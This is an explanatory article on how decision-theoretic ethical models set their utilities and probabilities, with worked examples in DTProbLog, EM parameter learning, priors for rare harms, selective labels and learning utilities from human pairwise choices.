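# Learning the numbers in decision-theoretic ethical models from data and human choices

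## What a decision-theoretic ethical model contains

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how to build machines that take ethical considerations into account in their decisions. Some of these machines follow fixed rules, such as a ban on lying to patients. Others compare the likely results of the available actions and select the action with the best results overall. A decision-theoretic ethical model makes this comparison with numbers. It ranks actions by expected utility, and its designers express ethical considerations in its utilities, probabilities and rules. Designers can set the numbers, which are the model's parameters, by hand or have an algorithm estimate them from data about the world and about people's choices.

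Expected utility is a weighted average. Every outcome has a utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome counts as being. It also has an outcome probability, the model's estimate of how likely the outcome is, given the situation and the action. Multiply the two for each outcome, add up the products, and the sum is the expected utility of the action:

$$EU(a \mid k) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid k, a)\, U(o)$$

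Here $a$ is the action, $k$ is what the system knows about the situation, and $o$ runs over the possible outcomes. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) uses a formula of this form for a hospital robot. The robot lacks some facts about the present, such as how urgent a call from room 3 is, and even with all the facts an action can have more than one outcome. The paper's $P$ averages over both uncertainties.

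### Writing the parts down

A model needs a set of actions, outcome probabilities, utilities, and background rules that connect them. The programming language DTProbLog keeps all of these visible. Van den Broeck, Thon and colleagues (2010), in *DTProbLog*, built it by adding decisions and utilities to ProbLog, which is itself a probabilistic version of the logic language Prolog. A program is a list of short statements:

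- `pedestrian(b)` states a fact: b is a pedestrian.
- `0.3::rain` states that it rains with probability 0.3.
- `dry :- rain, raincoat` is a rule. The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so a person stays dry if it rains and they have a raincoat.
- `?::umbrella` marks a decision for the solver to settle.
- `utility(dry, 60)` adds 60 to the score whenever `dry` is true.

Most of these lines come from KU Leuven's *Umbrella*, a tutorial example for the language. The chance of rain is 0.3 and the chance of wind is 0.5. Staying dry has utility 60, taking an umbrella −2, and taking a raincoat −20. An umbrella breaks if it is both rainy and windy, which has utility −40. With only the umbrella, the probability that it breaks is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the probability that the person stays dry is 0.85, so the expected utility is 60 × 0.85 − 40 × 0.15 − 2 = 43. The expected utility is 42 for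 taking neither, 40 for the raincoat alone, and 32 for both. Taking only the umbrella is therefore the best choice by one point, but if the chance of wind were 0.54, taking neither would be best.

Azzolini, Bellodi and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, give the general definition. A strategy $\sigma$ is one way of answering yes or no to every decision, so a program with $d$ decisions has $2^d$ strategies. A strategy still leaves the uncertain facts open. Each way of filling them in is a possible world $w$, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its separate facts. The utility of the strategy is then

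$$Util(\sigma) = \sum_{w} P_\sigma(w)\, R(w)$$

where $R(w)$ adds up the utilities of all the statements that are true in $w$. The solver returns the strategy with the highest total. (Listing the worlds one by one soon takes too long, so solvers compile the program into a compact diagram first.)

Doing nothing is also a strategy. In an example from Azzolini and colleagues, one action has a utility of −3 and a 0.1 probability of bringing about a result worth 4. A second action has a utility of −2 and a 0.7 probability of bringing about the same result. Doing nothing scores 0, the first action alone −2.6, the second alone 0.8, and both together −2.08. If the second action's probability were below 0.5, the best strategy would be to do nothing.

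### A car with two bad options

Van Otterlo (2018), in *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes*, uses DTProbLog to write "declarative decision-theoretic ethical programs" (ethical programs for short), which express ethical models as readable logical rules with probabilities and utilities. One of them concerns a self-driving car that can either run into a wall, killing its passenger, or drive on into whatever is on the road.

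The program's first line lists those two actions as options. The next lines state that the car perceives a baby, three pedestrians and a trash can ahead of it. A rule then links the decision to its consequences by stating that if the driver survives, everyone in front of the car dies. The remaining lines assign utilities of −30 to hitting the wall, −20 to a baby's death, −10 to each pedestrian's death and 0 to the trash can. Driving on therefore scores −20 − 3 × 10 = −50, against −30 for hitting the wall, so the program selects the wall.

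How much of this rests on one number? Keep everything else fixed and let a pedestrian's death cost $x$. Driving on now costs $20 + 3x$, so the car hits the wall only if

$$20 + 3x > 30, \quad \text{that is, if } x > 3.33.$$

At $x = 4$ the passenger dies, but at $x = 3$ the car drives on and kills four people to save one, even though the rules are the same. Other numbers can change more without altering the choice. The penalty for the passenger's death could rise from 30 to anything below 50. The baby's 20 could shrink almost to zero, because the three pedestrians, at 10 each, already balance the passenger. Doubling all the utilities would also change nothing, since only their ratios matter here. Van Otterlo notes that a program like this puts every value on one metric, and so requires a direct comparison between the values of different victims. The example, which is meant to show how the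 language works, in effect counts one passenger as three pedestrians, and van Otterlo offers no argument for that ratio.

The car program contains no probabilities, and adding one would create another break-even point. Suppose each person on the road has the same chance $p$ of failing to get clear. Driving on then has an expected cost of $50p$, and the car drives on whenever $p$ is below 0.6. An error about how quickly pedestrians get out of the way can therefore reverse the choice, as can an error about the value of their lives.

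The wording of the rules also affects what the program recommends. In ordinary ProbLog, according to its documentation, when alternatives are separated by semicolons, at most one of them is true. If the solver treats the car's two actions this way, doing neither is a third option. Van Otterlo's rule makes the deaths depend on the driver's survival, so doing neither also carries a penalty of 50. If the rule had made them depend on the action of driving on, doing neither would have carried no penalty, and the program would have recommended it.

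### Decisions that follow one another

The car makes only one choice. For a sequence of decisions, the standard model is the Markov decision process, which Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, define by five components. The first two are a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. Transition probabilities $T(s, a, s')$ give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward $R(s, a)$ is the utility gained at a single step. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the best policy has the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods a program uses to find a good policy by trial and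 error.

The hospital robot from Baum and colleagues, for example, serves three patients in separate rooms. Its state includes its position, its battery level and the waiting requests. At each decision it can answer a request or recharge. Designers who want lives to come before the robot's upkeep can make the reward for a rescue larger than the penalty for a flat battery.

Baum and colleagues doubt that any such setting is good enough. Suppose a robot is beside a patient who needs resuscitation. It has enough charge to resuscitate the patient but not to return to its charger afterwards, and more emergencies are very likely later. Leaving to charge can then have the higher expected utility, which makes it the best policy. Some ethicists would call that wrong, and people who saw it happen would stop trusting the robot. A designer could add a penalty for abandoning a patient, but enough later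 rescues would outweigh any finite penalty. A committed consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, might accept this. Baum and colleagues grant that adjusting the utilities might be enough for a full moral agent, one that also weighed how its choices affect trust. They don't think present machines are such agents, and they want explicit constraints as well.

This is a drawback of the whole approach, whoever sets the numbers. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that instilling ethics through numerical rewards fits most naturally with consequentialism. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) distinguishes norms, which designers often treat as binding at all times, from ethics, where a compromise between objectives is sometimes acceptable. Utilities are well suited to compromise,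 but an absolute prohibition is much harder to write as a number.

### Where the numbers come from

Van Otterlo raises this question about a later example, a program that decides which researcher may publish an archive's documents, and partly answers it by fitting the program's probabilities to records of past impact. Recorded outcomes like these are one source of data, and they can be used to estimate outcome probabilities because they show how often an action led to a result. They can't be used to estimate $x$, because even a complete register of road accidents doesn't record how bad a death is.

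Designers have to get utilities and weights from people. They can collect stated judgements, in which people say what should happen in a described case or which of two outcomes is better. MedEthEx, an adviser on medical dilemmas, learned from experts' decisions how to rank competing duties. Designers can also observe what people do and use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the rewards that would explain that behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine this with comparisons between pairs of behaviours to learn both what a value such as safety means in a given setting and how much weight each person gives it. Finally, a system can ask people questions while it operates. Abel and colleagues treat the correct utilities as a hidden fact about the world, and their simulated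 robot can ask a person about them before it acts, for a small penalty.

DTProbLog's tools can learn only some of the numbers in a model. In ProbLog's learning mode, a programmer can write `t(_)` in place of a probability, and the system will estimate it from examples. Writing `t(0.5)` starts the estimate at 0.5, and a plain number stays fixed. The documentation describes this marker for probabilities only. Utilities belong to the separate decision mode, which takes no evidence, so a designer who wants to learn them needs another method.

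One reason to learn the numbers is that a code of ethics can leave trade-offs open. Under the Society of American Archivists' 2012 code, which van Otterlo quotes, archivists should open archives to everyone while respecting the law and the rights of creators, owners and users. The code doesn't specify how large a breach of privacy a given gain in access would justify. Van Otterlo argues that codes of ethics are never complete, that the domains they govern are inherently uncertain, and that knowledge and even norms change over time. Van Otterlo proposes writing the agreed norms down as rules and learning only the rest from data.

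Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add that different people weigh the same values differently, and that estimating those weights from surveys takes too much human labour at scale. The model also has to specify what utility measures. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, observe that utility in simple dilemmas is usually just the number of survivors, while real cases call for something like well-being, and different measures of well-being can give different answers.

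### From medical advisers to reinforcement learning

The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues covers 49 papers describing 48 systems, and the early systems did little or no learning. In 2004 Anderson and colleagues presented two programs, Jeremy and W.D. Jeremy, based on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, calculated each option's utility and chose the option with the highest. W.D., named after the philosopher W. D. Ross, chose the action with the highest weighted sum of satisfied duties, and the user had to enter how far each action satisfied or violated each duty. Utilibot, a household robot that Cloos proposed in 2005, was to use a Markov decision process, though Tolmeijer and colleagues describe it as closer to a realistic thought experiment than to a machine. MedEthEx, in 2006, and its more general successor GenEth, in 2014, learned from experts' verdicts. Armstrong in 2015 and Abel and colleagues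 in 2016 considered agents that are unsure which utility function is right and learn which it is as they act.

In Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey, only about 10% of the papers took a pure learning approach, and more than half had no evaluation or only an informal one. They also found no purely consequentialist system that combined hand-written knowledge with learning. Van Otterlo's proposal, which is not on their list, is such a combination.

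Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found that work on ethics in reinforcement learning rose steadily from 2020 and was highest in 2023, the last full year they covered. Most of the papers they covered build in ethics by changing the reward function or the policy. Few research teams use the same test setting, so they tend to compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethics, which is a weak baseline. Most of the papers also don't specify who decides what counts as ethical.

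That omission matters because a learning algorithm fits whatever data it receives. The intended norm is the standard that the designers, or the profession they serve, want the model to follow. A divergence is any difference between what that norm requires and what the learned parameters make the model do. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a machine may learn the wrong rules, or fail on cases unlike its training data. Abel and colleagues cite an early example, a neural network that Marcello Guarini trained on labelled moral cases. The network was so sensitive to the mix of examples that it could learn different ethical rules for two actors if one appeared more often than the other.

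People can also give conflicting evidence about their own values. Van Otterlo cites research in which people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted others to buy them, but preferred a car that protects its passengers at all costs for themselves. A designer could estimate $x$, the cost of a pedestrian's death, from what these people approve of or from what they would buy. The first estimate could easily be above 3.33 and the second below it.

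## Learning probabilities from recorded outcomes

The usual way to estimate outcome probabilities from records of past cases is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter value that makes the recorded data most probable. Suppose an archive has released ten similar documents, and seven of them led to an influential publication. If each release has the same chance $p$ of doing so, the probability of these records is

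$$L(p) = p^7 (1-p)^3$$

The likelihood $L$ is about 0.0010 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0022 at $p = 0.7$. It is highest at $p = 0.7$, because the logarithm of $L$ stops rising where $7/p = 3/(1-p)$. The same calculation for $s$ successes in $n$ cases gives $s/n$, so with complete records the maximum likelihood estimate can be found by counting.

A single rule can cover many people. In a ProbLog example about a burglar alarm, the rule `0.7::hears_alarm(X) :- person(X)` gives every person the same 0.7 chance of hearing the alarm. To learn that number, the algorithm pools the data on every person in every record.

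### Records with gaps

Most records are incomplete. An archive may show that a publication succeeded but not whether the author's reputation or contacts helped it succeed. *Learning the Parameters of Probabilistic Logic Programs from Interpretations* (Gutmann, Thon and De Raedt, 2011) introduced LFI-ProbLog, an algorithm for such data in ProbLog. LFI stands for "learning from interpretations", where an interpretation is a list of what was true and false in one case. *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2013) presented a faster version.

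Both versions use expectation-maximisation, or EM, which fills the gaps with probabilities, counts as if those were data, and repeats:

1. Give each unknown probability a starting value, usually a random one.
2. For each record, build a compact formula for all the possible worlds that fit it. The algorithm does this slow step once and reuses the result.
3. Expectation: using the current probabilities, work out how likely each uncertain fact is to have been true in each record. A fact that the record settles counts as 1 or 0.
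4. Maximisation: replace each unknown probability with the average of those values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the likelihood stops rising.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$p_n^{\,i+1} = \frac{1}{Z_n}\sum_m \sum_k P_i(f_{n,k} \mid e_m)$$

where $e_m$ is record $m$, $f_{n,k}$ is the $k$-th case that the fact covers in that record (one person, say), $P_i$ uses the probabilities from round $i$, and $Z_n$ is the total number of such cases.

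The ProbLog manual has an example small enough to work by hand. There are two coins, and `someHeads` is true if at least one lands heads. In one record there were no heads at all. In another the first coin landed heads, and nobody noted the second. In the last, the first coin landed tails but there was a head, so the second coin must have landed heads. The first coin's estimate is 1/3 by counting. For the second coin the records contribute 0, an unknown and 1, and EM fills in the unknown with the current estimate $p$:

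$$p \leftarrow \frac{0 + p + 1}{3}$$

Starting from 0.8, the estimate moves to 0.6, then 0.533, then 0.511, and converges to 0.5. The software prints the same answers, 1/3 and 1/2, after 21 rounds.

When a result has several possible causes, EM also has to estimate how likely each one is to have occurred. Suppose the coins currently have probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, and a record shows only that at least one landed heads. The chance of that is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the first coin gets a count of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the second gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. These add up to more than 1 because both coins can land heads. ProbLog's *Noisy-or* tutorial describes the general pattern, in which several rules lead to the same conclusion, each works independently, and the conclusion fails only if all of them fail.

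Even when the records are complete, ProbLog's learning algorithm has to handle missing values, because ProbLog translates each rule that has a probability into a rule that always holds plus a hidden helper fact, which no data set contains. *Speeding-up ProbLog's Parameter Learning* (de Faria, Gusmão and colleagues, 2017) avoids the helper facts by solving for the best values directly. Suppose one rule produces a conclusion with probability $\theta_1$ in every case, and a second rule produces it with probability $\theta_2$ when some condition is met. If the conclusion held in 2 of 10 cases without the condition and 6 of 10 with it, then $\theta_1 = 0.2$ and $1 - 0.8(1-\theta_2) = 0.6$, so $\theta_2 = 0.5$. On 50 observations of a ship's power plant, this method took 2 seconds and ProbLog's took 5,498, and the two fits were almost equally good.

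Each round of EM improves the likelihood, but EM may not reach the highest likelihood possible. Gutmann and colleagues explain that missing values can create several local peaks. ProbLog's *Bayesian networks* tutorial says that results may differ from run to run because the starting values are random. This may not matter much in practice. When Gutmann and colleagues trained a classifier of university web pages from three different ranges of starting values, all three ended with the same accuracy.

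Another problem arises when the records contain no information about a parameter. Gutmann and colleagues treat its estimate as undefined and keep its previous value. The version by Fierens and colleagues assigns a probability of zero to any fact that plays no part in explaining the records. A designer could mistake either number for one learned from the records.

Fierens and colleagues tested the method on data generated from a program about smoking among friends, with known probabilities such as 0.2 for taking up smoking through stress. They hid up to 90% of the facts and had the algorithm estimate the probabilities. Its error shrank towards zero as the number of records grew to 200, though more slowly when more facts were hidden. This is good evidence that the algorithm works when the rules are right. The designers of an ethical program can't be sure their rules are right, because they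 wrote the rules themselves and have no known original to check them against.

### Small samples and rare harms

With little data, counting gives extreme answers. Two failures in two attempts give a success rate of exactly zero. The usual remedy is a prior, a statement of what the designer believed before seeing the data. For a single probability the convenient choice is a beta distribution, written Beta($a$, $b$), which acts like $a$ earlier successes and $b$ earlier failures. After $r$ successes in $n$ new cases the average estimate is

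$$\frac{a + r}{a + b + n}$$

With a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the estimated probability of success after two failures in two attempts is 1/4 instead of 0. Fierens and colleagues saw how much priors can matter when they compared LFI-ProbLog with a rival system, Alchemy, on the web pages of four universities. Alchemy fitted the held-out pages worse than LFI-ProbLog at three universities under its default settings, but better at all four with a strong prior.

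Counting works worst for rare harms, because a harm that hasn't yet been observed gets an estimated probability of zero and so drops out of the expected utility, however bad it would be. If the true chance of harm is $p$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so $n$ trials without harm can't rule out rates up to about $3/n$ at the usual 95% level. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" for more than 30 cases, to remind surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of operations that the risk might not be zero.

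The rule shows how much evidence a decision needs. Suppose opening a file has a benefit of 5 and a possible harm of 1,000. Opening it is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 0.5%. After 300 files without harm, the rate of harm could still be as high as 1%, which would make the expected utility 5 − 10 = −5. The archive would need about 600 files without harm before the upper limit fell to the break-even point. In general, the required number of harmless cases is three times the ratio of harm to benefit, so a harm 10,000 times as large as the benefit requires about 30,000.

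It doesn't follow that a program should use the upper limit as its probability. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a contrast agent, a substance that makes organs visible on X-rays. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new one has caused none in 167. Which is safer depends on the estimate:

| Estimate for the new agent | Risk | Safer agent |
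|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | New |
| Average, with a prior based on the old agent | 0.022% | New |
| Average, with all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.59% | Old |
| Rule of three | 1.8% | Old |

The prior in the second row has an average of 0.15% and carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients. The prior in the third row is supposed to be neutral, but it assigns a 50% probability to the new agent harming more than half of all patients, which nobody believed.

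A cautious estimate of an input can also make the final result less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate puts her chance of having the disorder below 2%. Winkler and colleagues instead use the average from a prior based on expert advice and get about 5%, so the cautious limit would have made her parents and doctors less worried. (Maximum likelihood estimates the false-positive rate as zero, which makes the disorder certain.) Winkler and colleagues recommend averages for calculations like this one and the full range of uncertainty when deciding whether to collect more data. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that pessimism compounds when several upper limits are combined, and that comparing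 one option's upper limit with another's ordinary estimate is incoherent.

ProbLog has extensions that keep track of this uncertainty. One is BetaProbLog, which Verreet, Derkinderen and colleagues developed in *Inference and Learning with Model Uncertainty in Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2022). It lets a programmer write `beta(10,90)::earthquake` instead of `0.1::earthquake`. The average is still 0.1, but the program can also report how likely a risk is to exceed a limit. Verreet and colleagues show that when the uncertain probabilities are independent, replacing each with its average gives the correct expected value. *Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables* (2018) argues that computing an expected utility requires the whole distribution, which is therefore too strong for a single choice. The distribution's shape does matter when one unknown rate governs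 two events that must both happen. If every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of both is 1/3, whereas squaring the average gives 1/4.

### Eleven records from an archive

Van Otterlo's archive program applies these methods to an ethical question. It decides which of four researchers gets to publish each of two documents first. One document, about Area 51, is worth 100 if it has an impact, and the other, about stamps, is worth 1. Each document can go to only one researcher, and no researcher can have both.

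A researcher can have an impact through "authority", which depends on their h-index (a measure of how much other scholars cite their work), or through "reach", which depends on the size of their social network. Van Otterlo first sets the probabilities by hand:

- authority: 0.9 with a high h-index, 0.2 with a low one
- reach: 0.9 with a large network, 0.1 with a small one
- help from a connected colleague: 0.5

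Carol has a low h-index and a large network, so her chance of an impact is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92. Ann has a high h-index and a small network, so her chance is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. The best plan gives Area 51 to Carol and the stamps to Ann, for a total of 92 + 0.91 = 92.91. Swapping them would give 91.92. Lowering the figure for a large network only slightly, from 0.9 to 0.88, would reverse the assignment.

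Van Otterlo then trains the program on eleven records, each listing a researcher, a document and whether there was an impact. Ann succeeded with documents t0, t1, t2 and t3 and failed with t5. Dan succeeded with t1 (recorded twice), t2 and t3. Bob and Carol each have one record, a failure with t5. The paper reports learned probabilities of 1.0 for authority with a high h-index, 0.99999999 for authority with a low one, 0.304 for a large network, 0.393 for a small one and 0.504 for help. The new plan gives Area 51 to Dan and the stamps to Ann, for a total of 101. Van Otterlo says this makes sense because both have high h-indices.

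The printed numbers don't fit the records. Only two records are about people with a low h-index, Bob and Carol, and both failed, so neither authority nor reach can have worked in either record. The expectation step counts both as 0, so the estimate for a low h-index should drop to 0/2 = 0 in one round, from any starting value below 1. Under the printed numbers, Bob's failure would have had a probability of about six in a billion, and Ann's would have been impossible.

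The most likely values are 8/9 for a high h-index, 0 for a low one, and 0 for both sizes of network. People with a high h-index succeeded in 8 of 9 records. Ann, who has a small network, did no better than Dan, for whom the program lists no network, so none of the success is attributed to the network.

| Researcher | Successes | Chance of impact, set by hand | With the printed learned values | With the likeliest values |
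|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 of 5 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Bob | 0 of 1 | 0.28 | 0.999999994 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 of 1 | 0.92 | 0.999999993 | 0 |
| Dan | 4 of 4 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.89 |

With the printed values, giving Area 51 to Dan is worth 100 and giving it to Carol is worth 99.9999993, a difference of less than a millionth of a point. Dan and Ann tie exactly, but if the printed 1.0 is rounded, Ann should have received the valuable document, because her small network adds a little to the same authority. With the most likely values, Dan and Ann still tie and get the two documents, but the total is 101 × 8/9 = 89.8, and Carol's prospects are zero instead of almost perfect.

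Van Otterlo probably ran a different program from the printed one, which has other gaps. The printed program never declares t0 to t5 as topics, so the recorded successes are impossible under its rules until someone adds those declarations. The rule for help can't fire because it requires help between a person and a document, while the program defines help between two people, and because the facts about who is connected to whom have different names from the ones the rules use. The records therefore contain no information about help, and the rule's probability of 0.504 is just its starting value or something close to it. Van Otterlo says in a footnote that the numbers come from EM with very little data and are only for illustration, and the example shows that a program with readable rules can still have learned numbers that nobody has checked.

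A prior would have made the result less extreme. If the designer backs each hand-set number with ten imaginary cases, the 0.2 for a low h-index counts as two successes in ten. Adding the real records and running EM by hand then gives Ann a chance of 0.90, Dan 0.89 and Carol 0.85, so Ann gets Area 51. With a hundred imaginary cases for each number, Carol scores 0.912 and Ann 0.909, so Carol keeps it. Eleven records are too few to settle who should get the document, so the answer depends on how much the designer trusts the original guesses.

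### A hard document or weak researchers

More records of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. All three failures involve t5. Bob and Carol had no other document, Ann succeeded with every document except t5, and Dan never had t5. The document may just have been dull, but the program can't represent that possibility because its rules for impact mention only the researcher. It therefore has to attribute the failures to the researchers, mostly to those with a low h-index.

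Statisticians call this confounding. Two possible causes vary together, so the data can't separate their effects. Another possible explanation is that t0 to t3 always succeed and t5 always fails, whoever has it. The program's best fit gives the eleven records a probability of (8/9)⁸ × 1/9, or about 4%, while this alternative gives them 100%. The better fit doesn't prove the alternative, which has a free number for every document and so can fit almost anything. But if it is right, Bob and Carol might do as well as Ann with any other document, and the records can't show whether they would. We would learn more from one trial of Carol with t1 than from another ten of Ann's.

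### Only people with access leave a record

Nobody knows how Carol would have done with t1, because nobody gave it to her. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which an outcome appears in the data only if an earlier decision allowed it to happen. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail as an example. Courts use risk scores to predict what defendants will do if released, but past records don't show what detained defendants would have done. In medicine, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the same problem in predicting neurological recovery, because treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes are observed. For the other patients, the paper uses experts' guesses about what would have happened, which it describes as imperfect.

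Retraining can make the problem worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a small example, which can be pictured as lending. Nine in ten applicants belong to one group and the rest to another, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has a single parameter, $\theta$, between 0 and some maximum $B$. At 0 the model accepts everyone, and above 0 it accepts only the smaller group. With full information the best value is 0. But if the lender starts anywhere above 0, it sees repayments only from the smaller group, and retraining on those pushes $\theta$ all the way to $B$. This happens even though the data contain no errors, and more of the same data wouldn't prevent it.

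The archive program would get stuck in the same way. With the most likely values, the estimated chance of an impact is zero for people with a low h-index, so they get no documents, the program gets no new records about them, and their estimate stays at 0 out of 2 permanently. Even if the next hundred documents were split equally between Ann and Dan and all failed, the estimate for a high h-index would only fall to 8/109, about 7%, and the program would still rank both above Carol.

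Valdrighi and colleagues propose a training method for when some people's outcomes are missing. The designer states a range for each such person's chance of success, which can be as wide as 0 to 1, and the algorithm trains on the most damaging values in that range. They prove that one round of retraining then produces a model within a bounded distance of the one that full information would give. The bound is tighter when fewer outcomes are missing and when the ranges are narrower. In their simulated lending experiments, the method performed nearly as well as training with every outcome visible. For Bob and Carol, though, a defensible range would be close to 0 to 1, so the guarantee would be weak.

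Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions is also difficult. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a judge may act on unrecorded information. If an archivist chose Ann after a conversation about the project, her h-index would seem, from the record, to explain her success. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that occur only if someone is accepted. The archive's outcomes are of the second kind, because a publication that was never written has no impact to measure.

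The archivists' code includes a norm of open access. Van Otterlo cites the dilemma of equal intellectual access, in which an archivist makes access unequal by giving more help to researchers judged to be better. The program does this when it awards documents by expected impact. Its utilities contain no term for equal access, so it diverged from the code before any learning took place. With the hand-set numbers, Bob would need a bonus of about 64 points to get the Area 51 document, while Carol would need none. After training to the most likely values, each of them would need about 89. Learning from the records favors people who already had access and succeeded, so a designer who wants equal access has to write it into the program as a rule or a utility.

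## Learning utilities from scored outcomes and stated choices

An algorithm can learn utilities from recorded outcomes if someone has also scored each case, though not from the outcomes alone. Derkinderen and De Raedt's *Algebraic Circuits for Decision Theoretic Inference and Learning* extends DTProbLog to do this. Each record includes only some of the facts of a case and a single total for how good or bad the case was. The algorithm has to work out how much each fact contributed to the total.

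Let $q_j$ be the facts noted in record $j$ and $\tilde u_j$ its total. The method takes the program's rules and probabilities as known, so the total to expect is

$$ceu(q_j) = \sum_m P(m \mid q_j)\, u(m)$$

where $u(m)$ is the total utility of possible world $m$. The algorithm looks for the utilities that minimise the average squared gap between the expected and recorded totals over all $M$ records:

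$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(ceu(q_j) - \tilde u_j\big)^2$$

It uses gradient descent, which starts from guesses and repeatedly moves every utility a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. For the utility of a fact $f_i$ being true, the slope is

$$\frac{2}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(ceu(q_j) - \tilde u_j\big)\,P(f_i \mid q_j)$$

If the expected total for a record is too high, that record lowers the utility of each fact in proportion to how likely the fact was to be true.

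In the umbrella program, suppose the records cover rainy days on which the person took the umbrella, but don't include whether it was windy. The total is 60 − 2 = 58 on calm days and −40 − 2 = −42 on windy days, when the umbrella breaks. The chance of wind is 0.5, so the totals average 8. If the designer knows every utility except $v$, the value of staying dry, the best fit solves $0.5v - 20 - 2 = 8$, which gives the correct 60. If the designer doesn't know the utility of a broken umbrella either, they can learn from these records only that the two unknown utilities add up to 20. Adding a record of a day without rain, with a total of 58, would let the designer find each one.

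Derkinderen and De Raedt tested the method on programs built from three small standard networks, with random utilities added. They hid each utility with a probability of one half, then trained the algorithm for 80 passes over 150 incomplete records. As training reduced the loss, the learned utilities moved closer to the true ones and predicted the totals of new cases better. In some runs the utilities later got worse because the algorithm began to fit chance patterns in the records. Predictions also got worse as more facts were missing. But decisions based on the learned utilities lost little expected utility compared with the best possible decisions, even when most facts were missing. This is plausible, since an error in a utility changes a decision only if it moves the program past a break-even point.

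The networks had to be small because larger ones needed too much memory. A more basic difficulty for ethical programs is that somebody has to supply the totals. A review board might be able to say that one release of documents went better than another, but few could say it went 17 points better. Derkinderen and De Raedt acknowledge that researchers usually lack such totals and instead infer utilities from people's preferences or behaviour.

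### From choices to differences in utility

People don't always make the same choice when they face the same two options. A random-utility model allows for this by adding a random error to each option's utility every time a person considers it. The person chooses A over B if

$$u_A + \varepsilon_A > u_B + \varepsilon_B, \quad \text{that is, if } \varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < u_A - u_B.$$

The probability of choosing A therefore depends on how the errors are distributed. A convenient assumption is that they are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such errors then follows the logistic distribution, so

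$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

Dividing this by the probability of choosing B and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = u_A - u_B$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A over B, which equals the difference in their utilities. If 73% of choices favor A, the difference is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If 88% do, it is about 2, and if 95% do, about 3. Some researchers instead use scores $p = e^u$, so the chance of choosing A is $p_A/(p_A + p_B)$.

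*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three patients, in which 100 people compare each pair. Patient a beats b 63 times, b beats c 58 times, and a beats c 72 times. The log-odds are 0.53 for a over b and 0.32 for b over c. In the model, these must add up to the log-odds for a over c, which would give a about 70% of the choices against c instead of 72%. The best fit spreads the mismatch over all three pairs and predicts 64%, 59% and 71%.

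The unit of utility in this model is the typical size of the errors. The model would therefore assign larger differences in utility to someone who answered more consistently, even if they cared no more about the outcomes. The differences also depend on the assumed distribution of the errors. If it is normal, as in the Thurstone-Mosteller model in its usual scaling, a 73% majority means a difference of 0.61.

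### Choices that involve risk

An expected-utility program has to decide which risks are worth taking, and choices between certain outcomes don't show which risks people would take. Suppose 95% of people choose a working transplant over remaining on dialysis, and 95% choose dialysis over death. The Bradley-Terry utilities are then 6, 3 and 0. A program with these numbers would recommend that a dialysis patient have any transplant operation with a better than 50% chance of success, even if failure meant death. But their choices involved no risk, so these people could have given the same answers even if they would all refuse an operation with a 90% chance of success.

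If people answered without errors, their choices would reveal even less. We would learn only the order of the three outcomes, so utilities of 100, 60 and 0 would fit as well as 100, 95 and 0.

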